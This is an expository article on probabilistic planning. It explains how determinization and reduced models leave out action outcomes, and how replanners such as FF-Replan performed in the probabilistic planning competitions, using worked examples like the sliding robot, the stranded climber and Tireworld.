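# Ignored outcomes in probabilistic planning: determinization, reduced models and replanning

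## What must a planner consider when actions have several outcomes?

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In classical planning, every action has one certain result, so a plan can be a simple list of steps. In probabilistic planning, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the best next step depends on which one occurred. The planner (the program that looks for the plan) is given the probability of each outcome. Considering every outcome takes a lot of computation, so many planners use a simpler model that leaves out some outcomes or their probabilities, even though those outcomes can still occur when the agent acts.

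Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a robot traveling along a sidewalk next to a street. The robot slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Leaving sliding out of the model makes planning easier, but a robot that does slide then has no instructions for where it ends up and has to work out a new plan while standing in the road.

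### States, policies and expected cost

A *state* describes the situation as far as the model represents it, usually as a list of variables and their values, such as a robot's position, its speed and whether it is still on the sidewalk. An *action* taken in a state leads to one of several *outcomes*, each with its own probability. Younes, Littman and colleagues created the language PPDDL for the contest described in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005). PPDDL lists an action's possible effects with their probabilities, which must sum to 1.

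Adding a start state, one or more goal states and a cost for each action makes this a *stochastic shortest path problem*, or SSP. The states form a set S and the actions a set A. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the cost C(s, a) is positive everywhere except in goal states. The planner aims to reach a goal at the least expected cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced the name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, although the problem already had three others. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still starts from the same definition.

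The solution to an SSP is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. A fixed list of steps will generally not do, because the robot needs one instruction if it stayed on the sidewalk and another if it slid. Write V(s) for the least expected cost of reaching a goal from state s. In a goal state V is zero. Everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

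The expected total cost of an action is its own cost plus the average remaining cost from the states it may lead to, weighted by probability. The best action has the smallest total. Each possible next state has its own term in the sum, so a planner that ignores an outcome removes a term or changes its weight.

For the sidewalk robot, one term can change which speed is best. Suppose, for illustration, that a single stretch of sidewalk separates it from the goal, and that the stretch costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Let X be the expected cost of getting to the goal from the street. High speed then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1X, and low speed 2 + 0.02X. The two are equal when X is 12.5. If X is 5, the robot should go fast, at an expected cost of 1.5 rather than 2.1. If X is 50, it should go slowly, at 3 rather than 6. A planner that ignores the sliding outcome compares 1 with 2 and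 chooses high speed whatever X is.

Value iteration is a common way to solve the equation. The algorithm starts with a guess for the value of every state, computes the right-hand side of the equation for each one, stores the results as the new values and repeats until they stop changing. Each sweep covers every outcome of every action in every state.

### Proper policies and dead ends

A policy is *proper* if it reaches a goal with probability 1. The standard theory of SSPs assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that under these assumptions, and some technical ones that hold whenever the choice of actions is finite, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

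The first condition usually requires a policy that succeeds from every state. This excludes *dead ends*, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* as states from which every policy has probability zero of reaching the goal. They point out that the condition therefore leaves out many problems people care about, such as an aircraft that may crash in a storm or a robot in a building with staircases. Value iteration does not converge on dead ends because their cost grows with every sweep.

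Some dead ends are avoidable because a proper policy exists from the start state. Others are unavoidable, as in a PPDDL example where an agent defuses a bomb by dunking a package in a toilet. Each dunk has a 0.05 chance of clogging the toilet, and the goal requires an unclogged one. If the agent knows which package holds the bomb, its best policy succeeds with probability 0.95. A model without the clogging outcome would give a probability of 1 but lead to the same action, since nothing else defuses the bomb. For the sidewalk robot, which has a second speed available, leaving out an outcome can make both the predicted probability and the choice of action wrong.

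Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to modify the expected-cost criterion when no policy is certain to succeed. The first assigns a finite penalty D to failure. A state with a small chance ε of success can then have an expected cost of D + ε, which is worse than that of a dead end. They therefore let the agent give up and accept the penalty D whenever continuing would cost at least that much, which caps the Bellman equation at D. The second handles failures with no finite penalty, such as deaths on a mountain. Every policy then has infinite expected cost, so they first maximize the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Suppose the street is a dead end for the robot and it has ten stretches to cover, each with the risk given above. Its probability of arriving is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, at low speed and about 35% at high speed.

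The term "dead end" has narrower and wider uses. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a particular policy, as states from which that policy never reaches the goal, although another might. In *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, Hofmann and Geffner (2024) count a state as a dead end if no policy is sure to succeed from it. If the best policy from a state has a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of disaster, that state is a dead end by their definition but not by that of Kolobov and colleagues.

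### Why the full model is hard to solve

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that linear programming can solve Markov decision problems, the wider class that includes SSPs, in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits needed to write down the probabilities and costs.

Planning is difficult because the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no variable. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a toy sand-castle problem with two such variables, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, which give four states. Twenty variables give 1,048,576 states, and forty give about 1.1 trillion. With twenty variables, a full table of transition probabilities for just one action would also have about 1.1 trillion entries, one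 for each pair of states. Compact languages such as PPDDL avoid writing out the table, but deciding from such a compact description whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the description.

Classical planning, in which each action has a single certain outcome, is easier than probabilistic planning. It is still hard in the worst case, but it belongs to a lower complexity class, and decades of work have produced fast heuristic planners for it. That explains the lasting appeal of *determinization*, which turns a probabilistic problem into a classical one. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) still describes planning on a determinized model, and replanning as needed, as a strong practical baseline.

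A planner that knows its start state can also save work by considering only the states it can reach from there. If a problem has two actions with three outcomes each, and every outcome leads to a new state, then each state has six successors. The planner can reach 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 states within three steps. This number falls quickly if the planner ignores some of the outcomes.

| Outcomes kept per action | States reachable within three steps | New states at the tenth step |
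|---|---|---|
| 3 | 259 | 60,466,176 |
| 2 | 85 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 15 | 1,024 |

Real problems grow more slowly than this because different paths often lead to the same state, but the saving is still real. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) note in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that the running time of heuristic search algorithms, which explore outward from the start state, depends heavily on how many states are reachable.

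### What a reduced model leaves out

A *reduced model* keeps the states, actions, costs, start and goals of the full model and changes only the transitions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write θ(s, a) for the set of outcomes that have positive probability when the agent takes action a in state s. A reduced model has its own set θ′(s, a), and the definition requires that

$$\theta'(s,a) \subseteq \theta(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

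A reduced model can drop outcomes but never add any, and one that drops none is the full model. It can drop different outcomes in different states, and portfolios of reduced models use this flexibility.

The probabilities that remain no longer sum to 1, and the usual remedy is to divide each by their total:

$$T'(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s,a,s')}{\sum_{u \in \theta'(s,a)} T(s,a,u)} \quad \text{for } s' \in \theta'(s,a)$$

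If an action has outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reduced model drops the last, renormalizing raises the other two to about 0.78 and 0.22. For the sidewalk robot, dropping the slide raises the chance of staying on the sidewalk from 0.9 to 1 at high speed and from 0.98 to 1 at low speed. The renormalized model therefore omits the slide and also wrongly treats the two speeds as equally safe. The lost probability can be shared among the remaining outcomes in other ways, but none of them restores the dropped state.

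### Three ways to ignore an outcome

The most direct way to ignore an outcome is to delete it from the model. Unless another route reaches the state that the outcome leads to, the planner never examines that state, and the resulting policy has no action for it. Röger and Keller (2018) warn in their lecture course *Planning and Optimization* that keeping only one outcome per action can cut off important parts of the state space, resulting in a poor policy or an unsolvable problem.

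A planner can also keep an action's outcomes but discard their probabilities, as in fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning. Each action has a set of possible results, and the planner must be ready for all of them. FOND planning usually assumes fairness. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines this to mean that if an agent applies an action infinitely often, each of the action's possible effects occurs infinitely often. An action that can succeed will therefore succeed eventually if the agent keeps trying it. According to Hofmann and Geffner, the policies that reach the goal with probability 1 are exactly those that solve the FOND version of the problem, so a planner can find them without knowing the probabilities.

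For other questions, the probabilities matter a great deal. In a FOND model, the robot's two speeds have the same two possible results, sidewalk or street. Both speeds count as solutions if the robot can get back from the street, and neither does if it cannot, so the model doesn't capture the difference between a 2% and a 10% risk. Worst-case planning doesn't capture it either, and always prefers high speed, because the worst case costs 1 + X at high speed and 2 + X at low speed. A FOND planner can still prepare a way out of the street, which it could not do if that outcome were deleted from the model.

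The last way is to turn each outcome into a separate action with a guaranteed result and let the planner pick. "Go fast" becomes two actions, "go fast and stay on the sidewalk" and "go fast and slide". This is all-outcomes determinization, which a later version of the planner FF-Replan adopted. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) says the planner may "select the most helpful outcome". *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) calls a plan found this way a weak plan, because it reaches the goal only if the right outcomes happen to occur.

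On the sidewalk the planner picks "go fast and stay", at a cost of 1, as if the slide did not exist. But if the goal is on the far side of the street, it may pick "go fast and slide" as a shortcut, relying on an accident that happens one time in ten. Deletion could never produce that plan. This method also does not shrink the set of reachable states. In the earlier count, two actions with three outcomes each become six deterministic actions, and all 259 states remain. The solution is simpler, however, because a three-step deterministic plan needs an action in only three states, while a policy for three steps of the full model needs one in up to 13.

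All three methods start from a full model that contains the ignored outcomes, so a planner with enough time could restore them. Other effects are missing from the full model itself. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes an autonomous car that drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes pedestrians, because its model doesn't account for how undesirable that is. Even if a planner solved that model exactly, with every outcome and probability included, the car would still drive through the puddle at full speed.

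## What does determinization discard?

FF-Replan is the planner that made determinization popular, and its whole procedure fits into five steps. The classical planner FF, by Hoffmann and Nebel, does all of the planning. Yoon and colleagues describe the rest:

1. Before the agent acts, FF-Replan turns the probabilistic problem into a deterministic one. It does this only once.
2. It looks up the current state in a table of states and actions, which starts out empty.
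3. If the state is missing, it gives FF the deterministic problem with the current state as the start. FF returns a list of actions. FF-Replan works out which states the agent would pass through if every action had its planned result, and stores each state with its action.
4. It translates the stored action back into the probabilistic action it came from, and the agent carries that out.
5. The agent observes the new state, and FF-Replan returns to step 2 until the agent reaches a goal.

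As long as execution follows the plan, each new state is already in the table and FF does not run again. An unexpected state is usually not in the table, so FF makes a new plan from there, using the same deterministic problem. That problem still excludes any outcome the determinization left out, even after the outcome has occurred, so the new plan may run the same risk again.

*POrTAL* (2025), which presents a planner influenced by FF-Replan, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table. The table is on the way to the desk, so the robot should check it in passing. FF-Replan plans for only one possibility, so it will generally send the robot to the desk first and then back to the table if the cup isn't there. More computing time does not help, because the plan still ignores the other possibility.

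What FF-Replan can miss depends on the determinization in step 1. The version that won the first probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, kept only the most likely outcome of each action, while the later version kept every outcome.

### Most-likely-outcome determinization

Keeping only the most probable outcome hides dangers, as with the sliding robot, but it can also hide the outcome the agent wants. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2013), in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, consider a robot action that fails with probability 0.6. The robot needs only 2.5 tries on average to succeed. But the determinized action always fails, so the planner will never use it, even if there is no other way to reach the goal.

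In the air-travel benchmark Zenotravel, each action takes effect only after a "complete" step, which has a very small chance of success. The agent must repeat this step until it works. Most-likely-outcome determinization discards the successful outcome, and *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) reports that this makes the goal unreachable. The planner FF then finds no plan, although the agent could solve the problem by repeating the step.

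Determinization can discard both the benefits and the dangers of an action. *Practical Resolution Methods for MDPs in Robotics Exemplified with Disassembly Planning* (Suárez-Hernández, Torras and Alenyà, 2019) models a robot arm that takes hard drives apart. One of its actions is to bash a component with a hammer. This has a 0.25 chance of freeing the component from its screws and a 0.10 chance of breaking it. The hammer independently has a 0.05 chance of breaking. The most likely outcome, with probability 0.65 × 0.95 or about 0.62, is that nothing happens. If the determinized model keeps only that outcome, the action has no effect, so a planner has no reason to use or avoid it.

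Yoon and colleagues mention another rule, which keeps the outcome that makes the most new facts true. They add that any rule may neglect an important outcome, and that it is easy to design problems on which a given rule does badly. Pineda and Zilberstein instead learn which outcomes to keep by testing the choices on small problems.

### All-outcomes determinization

All-outcomes determinization avoids the choice. It turns bashing, which has eight outcomes including the one in which nothing happens, into up to eight deterministic actions. The planner can then select the action that frees the component and leaves the hammer intact.

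Because nothing is deleted, Yoon and colleagues can guarantee that FF-Replan will choose an action only if it begins some sequence of steps with a non-zero probability of reaching the goal. FF is also complete, which means that it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. FF-Replan can therefore find a plan that might succeed if the agent has any chance of reaching the goal, and it stops choosing actions if the agent is in a dead end. This is enough for Zenotravel, where the planner selects "complete and succeed" and the agent can try the step again if it fails.

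The guarantee is weak, however, because a non-zero probability can be very small. A plan that needs ten outcomes in a row, each with probability 0.1, works one time in ten billion, yet the planner rates it exactly as good as a plan of ten certain steps. Röger and Keller call this determinization "utterly optimistic".

Accidental shortcuts like the slide across the street also occur in Blocksworld, where a gripper stacks blocks into towers. An attempt to pick up a block may drop it on the table. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but in the determinized model, "pick up and drop" is a single action. Yoon and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts explain why FF solved some of these problems faster with all outcomes than with only the most likely ones. They expect the resulting plans to be less accurate.

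In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) devised a small problem on which both determinizations fail. A climber is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one step and carries a 0.4 chance of a fatal fall. The climber can instead call for help, after which someone is certain to put the ladder back, and then climb down safely, which takes two steps in total.

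In the full model, calling for help is better because it raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 1. It also has the lower expected cost unless the penalty for death is very small. If each step costs 1 and a fall adds the finite penalty D from the previous section, climbing alone has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4D and getting help costs 2, so getting help is better whenever D is above 2.5.

Most-likely-outcome determinization deletes the fall because a safe descent is more likely, with probability 0.6. The one-step and two-step plans then both appear safe, so the climber takes the shorter one. All-outcomes determinization keeps the fall as a separate action, "climb and fall", which a planner has no reason to select. The climber still chooses the one-step plan because "climb and arrive" remains available. Replanning cannot correct the mistake because the fall is fatal.

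### How many actions does all-outcomes determinization create?

When an action has several independent random effects, each combination of results is a separate outcome, so the number of deterministic actions can grow exponentially. Röger and Keller give the example of an action that sets n yes-or-no variables at random, which has 2ⁿ outcomes. With ten variables, one probabilistic action becomes 1,024 deterministic ones. Yoon and colleagues note the same kind of growth when random effects are nested, although the nesting in the first two competitions was too shallow to cause trouble.

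*A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning* (Keller and Eyerich, 2011) avoids the growth by splitting an action into steps that the planner applies in order. The first step might set the first variable to yes or no, the second step the second variable, and so on. Ten variables then need about 20 small actions, two for each variable, and the planner can reproduce any of the 1,024 outcomes by applying one action for each variable.

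An extra variable keeps the pieces in order. It is 0 between actions, and every ordinary action requires it to be 0. Starting a split action changes the variable so that only the next piece is applicable, and the last piece sets it back to 0. The first piece has the full cost of the action, and the remaining pieces have cost 0. Some effects depend on a condition that an earlier piece may already have changed, so Keller and Eyerich first copy the old values of the variables and then test the conditions on the copies.

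They tried this on the Canadian Traveler's Problem, in which a traveler discovers whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. A map with 50 locations had 278 probabilistic actions. The usual method turned them into 29,744 deterministic actions, and the new one into 3,550, but the new method's plans contain more steps. This smaller all-outcomes determinization is just as optimistic, because the planner still picks the result of every action.

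### Log-probability costs

A planner that picks its own outcomes can still account for probabilities if unlikely outcomes cost more. In *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*, Jiménez, Coles and Smith give each deterministic action a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its outcome's probability. An outcome with probability 1 costs 0, one with probability 0.6 costs 0.51, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.61.

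The logarithm is there because classical planners add costs, whereas probabilities multiply. For a plan that relies on outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

$$-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \dots - \ln p_n = -\ln(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n).$$

The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one most likely to go exactly as planned. In Blocksworld, picking up a block succeeds three times in four, and planning on success costs 0.29. Planning on dropping the block costs 1.39, which makes that shortcut much less attractive.

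This also solves the climber problem. Climbing alone has a cost of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Calling for help and using the ladder both have certain outcomes, so their total cost is 0. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* notes that, of the three schemes Little and Thiebaux compared, only this one makes the right choice here, but that it is still suboptimal on many other problems.

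Jiménez and colleagues tested the idea by running two versions of the planner LPG. One searched for the plan with the lowest log cost, and the other took the first plan it found. The low-cost plans generally reached the goal in fewer actions, in some problems by a factor of about ten, because they broke down less often. They also solved more problems in most of the six test domains. In Zenotravel the fast version did better, because the search for a low-cost plan took too much of the available time.

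A log cost reflects the probability of only one sequence of outcomes, but an action may have several good outcomes. Suppose that action A has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and that both reach the goal. Action B reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. Determinization splits A into two actions that cost 0.69 each, while B costs 0.51. The planner therefore picks B, which has a 40% risk of failure, even though A is certain to succeed.

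*Incremental contingency planning for recovering from critical outcomes in high-probability seed plans* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2017) describes the same error in an action with three outcomes. Two of them, each with probability 0.3, make a fact x true, while the third, with probability 0.4, makes a different fact true. A planner that minimizes log costs would probably rely on the third, although the chance of obtaining x is 0.6. The hammer has the same problem because its 0.25 chance of removing the screws is divided among four outcomes, depending on whether the component also comes loose and whether the hammer breaks. The lowest-cost outcome of the four has a cost of 2.13, whereas a single outcome with probability 0.25 would have a cost of 1.39.

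One remedy is to create a deterministic action for each combination of facts that an action can bring about, and give it that combination's total probability. E-Martín and colleagues rejected this because it would add too many actions. Instead, they stopped determinizing and estimated the probability of each fact across all the outcomes.

Log costs also leave out what happens if the planned outcome does not occur. For the sidewalk robot, staying on the sidewalk has a log cost of 0.11 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed, so the planner always chooses low speed, even when the robot could easily get back from the street.

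The omission matters most when the agent can retry a failed action. An action that succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise changes nothing will succeed eventually if the agent keeps trying. Its log cost is 0.92, which is higher than the 0.69 for a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise kills the agent.

### Self-loop determinization

Keyder and Geffner (2008), in *The HMDP Planner for Planning with Probabilities*, set costs in a way that does allow for repeated attempts. They assume that an action either has the planned outcome, with probability p, or leaves the agent where it was. If a try costs c and success leads to state s′, the expected cost Q of repeating the action until it works satisfies

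$$Q = c + (1-p)\,Q + p\,V(s'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{c}{p} + V(s').$$

The deterministic model replaces an action's probability of success with a higher cost. An action that costs 1 and works with probability 0.4 costs 2.5 in the deterministic model, because it takes 2.5 tries on average to succeed. If every failure in the real problem leaves the state unchanged, an optimal plan for the deterministic model is also optimal for the full one.

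In other problems the assumption is false, and it replaces every unwanted outcome with a free return to the starting point. Climbing down alone then costs 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is less than the 2 steps needed to get help. The model treats a fatal fall as a failed attempt that leaves the climber back on the roof. Splitting an action with several good outcomes also remains a problem. If each attempt at A or B from the earlier example costs 1, their adjusted costs are 2 and 1.67, and the planner still prefers B.

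Keyder and Geffner acknowledge that their simplification ignores undesired effects, and their planner, HMDPP, does not rely on it alone. HMDPP uses the self-loop costs only to estimate each state's distance from the goal. It identifies risky states with a second estimate, computed from a small abstract version of the problem in which actions keep their alternative outcomes. It first finds the actions that do best on this second estimate, then selects one of them that also brings the agent closer to the goal.

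Another way to repair the method is to charge for getting back. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) uses self-loop determinization for robots because the two standard determinizations offer no natural way to combine an action's cost with its probability. It adds an upper bound on the cost of recovering from a failure. If a successful attempt costs c and a failed one costs c′ including the recovery, the same algebra as above gives a price of

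$$c + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c'.$$

The choice of speed on the sidewalk now depends on how bad the street is, as it should. If a slide costs c′ at either speed, low speed has the lower cost when c′ is above about 11. A fatal fall has no finite recovery cost, so climbing alone has infinite cost and the climber calls for help. The improvement depends on someone supplying, for each action, the cost of undoing the outcomes that the planner isn't counting on.

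### Weighing cost against likelihood

Log-probability costs have a further drawback, which is that they ignore the original costs of the actions. A detour of a thousand certain steps is free. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez therefore add the two together and give each outcome the weight

$$W(s,a,s') = \alpha\,C(s,a) - \ln T(s,a,s').$$

The parameter α sets how much the original cost counts. At α = 0 only the probabilities matter, and as α grows the method approaches ordinary all-outcomes determinization. In the paper's example, one action costs 5 and reaches a given state with probability 0.9, and another costs 1 and reaches the same state with probability 0.4. With α = 1 the weights are 5.1 and 1.9, so the planner chooses the lower-cost action. With α below about 0.2 it would choose the more reliable one.

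For the climber, the choice changes at α = 0.51:

| Determinization | Climb alone | Get help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely-outcome | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All-outcomes | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| Log-probability | 0.51 | 0 | Help |
| Self-loop, no recovery cost | 1.67 | 2 | Climb |
| Cost-likelihood, α = 1 | 1.51 | 2 | Climb |
| Cost-likelihood, α = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.2 | Help |

If an action departs from the plan with a small probability q, then −ln(1 − q) is close to q, and dividing the whole weight by α gives roughly C + q/α. The planner therefore behaves as if every departure from the plan cost about 1/α. That may be a reasonable average, but it assigns the same cost to a dropped screw and a broken neck. Adjusting α doesn't help with split outcomes either, because A and B get the same added cost, so B has the lower total cost for every α.

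Suárez-Hernández and colleagues used this weighting for their disassembly robot and compared it with the two standard determinizations. In simulation, they ran each method 150 times on five simple devices and 150 times on five devices with hidden parts. Every action cost 1, and breaking a tool or component could lead to a dead end. They exaggerated the chances of breakage so that the choice of route would matter.

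On the simple devices the weighted versions succeeded in 61% to 67% of runs, about the same as all-outcomes determinization at 65%, while most-likely-outcome determinization reached 56%. The devices with hidden parts separated the methods more clearly:

| Determinization | Success rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| All-outcomes | 50% | 21.3 |
| Most-likely-outcome | 55% | 20.3 |
| Cost-likelihood, α = 0 | 68% | 22.5 |
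| Cost-likelihood, α = 0.4 | 63% | 20.7 |
| Cost-likelihood, α = 1 | 55% | 19.8 |

With 150 runs per method, chance can easily shift a success rate by four points, so the order of neighboring rows means little. The gap between 50% and 68% is too large to attribute to chance. Both methods chose from the same list of outcomes and differed only in that one penalized the unlikely ones more. The safer plans were about one step longer than the all-outcomes plans.

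Robot planners still combine all-outcomes determinization with a penalty for unlikely outcomes. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) uses the determinization because its optimism encourages a robot to explore when its model is uncertain. It adds the penalty because the same optimism leads to bad policies when the useful outcomes are rare.

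## When does replanning make up for an ignored outcome?

FF-Replan can easily fail on small problems like the climber's, but it won the first probabilistic planning competition, in 2004. Ten planners from seven research groups took part. The organizers, Younes and colleagues, set twenty new problems and ran a server that simulated the world. It sent the current state, the planner replied with an action, and the server drew one of that action's outcomes at random. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times, and unfinished attempts scored zero.

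Fourteen of the twenty problems were versions of Blocksworld or Boxworld. In Boxworld, trucks and planes deliver boxes to cities, and a truck has a 0.2 chance of ending up in the wrong city. Neither domain has dead ends, so the agent can pick up a dropped block again or drive on from the wrong city. Yoon and colleagues report that FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of these 14 problems. The runner-up, mGPT, which worked with the full probabilistic model, did so on 5.

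FF-Replan did worse than most other entrants on the remaining six problems, several of which Younes and colleagues had designed to defeat replanners. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts for the version that competed, which kept only the most likely outcomes, and for the all-outcomes version, which Yoon and colleagues tested later. The last column gives the average number of successes expected from the best possible policy.

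| Problem | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Tireworld | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tireworld with paid help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Zenotravel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Tireworld, a car drives across a road network and has a 0.15 chance of a flat tire on every move. It can carry one spare, available only at certain locations, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. The best policy makes detours to collect spares and succeeds with probability 0.57. Spares are useless to a planner that ignores flats, and FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, matching the rate expected from the shortest route, while mGPT succeeded in 16.

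In Exploding Blocksworld, each time the agent puts down a block that has not yet detonated, the block has a 0.3 chance of detonating and destroying whatever is underneath. Once a block has detonated, it is safe to put down. The usual Blocksworld strategy starts by putting every block on the table, which has a 92% chance of destroying the table by the seventh block. The best policy sets blocks off on top of other blocks that the goal does not require. FF-Replan seldom succeeded, but the other entrants, including those that reasoned about probabilities, never did.

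Towers of Hanoise is the disk-stacking puzzle with a risk of losing a disk. The agent may move two disks at once, which saves steps but is riskier early on. Always moving two disks succeeds with probability 0.37, which matches the 11 successes of the all-outcomes version. Switching from moving one disk to moving two at the right moment raises the probability to 0.62.

Younes and colleagues attributed FF-Replan's victory mainly to the large share of classical problems with some noise added.

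### The 2006 competition

The second competition had nine domains with 15 problems each, and again allowed 30 attempts per problem. Bonet and Givan (2006), in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*, report that the winner, FPG, reached the goal in 54% of the 4,050 attempts. FF-Replan was not an official entrant, but Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on the same problems. These are the success rates, with the best of the four official entrants for comparison:

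| Domain | Dead ends | All outcomes | Most likely outcome | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 77% | 100% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Random | No | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Zenoworld | No | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |
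| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 69% | 91% |

The all-outcomes version beat every official entrant in five of the nine domains and came second in the other four. It averaged 77% across the domains, while the version that had won in 2004 averaged 41%, which would have put it behind FPG. Both versions replanned in the same way, so much of the success in 2006 came from keeping outcomes available to the planner.

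Replanning did surprisingly well in domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues explain that FF was fast enough to solve large problems that planners using the full model could not, and that the problems were easier than they looked. The exploding blocks mattered much less than in 2004, and many Tireworld problems needed no careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky in having few flat tires. They conclude that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of probabilistic planning, and suggest that future organizers run a replanner on their problems to check that it fails.

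A planner can also have a high success rate and still waste actions. In Blocksworld, the all-outcomes version averaged 73 actions per successful attempt, while the entrant FOALP solved every problem with an average of 37.

### Probabilistically interesting problems

FF-Replan's results led some people to suggest that probabilistic planning might not need probabilities at all. Little and Thiebaux responded by describing the problems on which determinization loses something important, which they called *probabilistically interesting*. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes their three conditions:

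1. There is more than one route from the start to a goal.
2. Where two routes separate, the agent has a choice of actions that changes the probability of ending up on each route.
3. There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. In some state on the way to a goal, one action has a higher probability of leading to the dead end than another, and both actions leave some chance of reaching a goal.

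The "not trivially" clause excludes actions that can only lead to failure. All-outcomes determinization avoids those, because no plan that starts with such an action reaches the goal. The bomb in the toilet fails the third condition because the agent has no safer way to defuse it. Ordinary Blocksworld fails it because it has no dead ends, and *ASNets* (2019) gives this as the reason replanning can solve the probabilistic version. The climber on the roof meets all three conditions.

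*ReTrASE*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, gives another example, in which a gremlin wants to break an airplane and survive. It can pick up a hammer and hit the plane, which takes two steps and kills the gremlin nine times in ten. It can also pick up a screwdriver and a wrench and tamper with the plane, which takes three steps and is safe. All-outcomes determinization makes the hammer plan look better because it is one step shorter.

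The conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a determinizing planner to do worse, although the blog post presents them as both. The climber's problem meets them, yet log-probability costs lead to the right choice. And if costs matter as well as success, a planner can score far below the best policy even without dead ends. In the 2004 version of Tireworld with paid help, a driver with a flat and no spare can always call a breakdown service for 100, the same amount that reaching the goal earns. FF-Replan reached the goal in every attempt. But a planner that takes the shortest route and pays for help whenever necessary has an expected score of −29, while the best policy scores almost 45.

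### Triangle tireworld

Little and Thiebaux also designed a version of Tireworld in which the shortest route is the worst one. The locations form a triangle, with roads between neighbors, and the car must drive from one corner to another. According to *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024), every move causes a flat with probability 0.5, and the car can carry one spare at a time, which it can collect only at certain locations. If it gets a flat when no spare is available, it can take no further action.

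According to *Action Schema Networks* (2017), the spares are placed so that the most reliable policy takes the longest path, along the outside edge of the triangle. If every stop on a route has a spare, a flat only delays the trip by the time needed to change the tire. On a route without spares, the chance of making six moves without a flat is 1 in 64. A direct route without spares becomes exponentially less likely to succeed as the triangle grows.

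Replanning is useless here because the car has no choices left when the ignored outcome occurs. It should have chosen a different road several moves earlier. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) still uses the domain for this reason, as a worst case for a planner that greedily pursues intermediate goals.

### How later competitions changed

In *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018*, Geißer, Speck and Keller write that the competition organizers shifted to probabilistically interesting problems because determinization had become dominant. From 2011 the organizers also used RDDL instead of PPDDL, since RDDL can describe simultaneous actions and random events that the agent did not cause.

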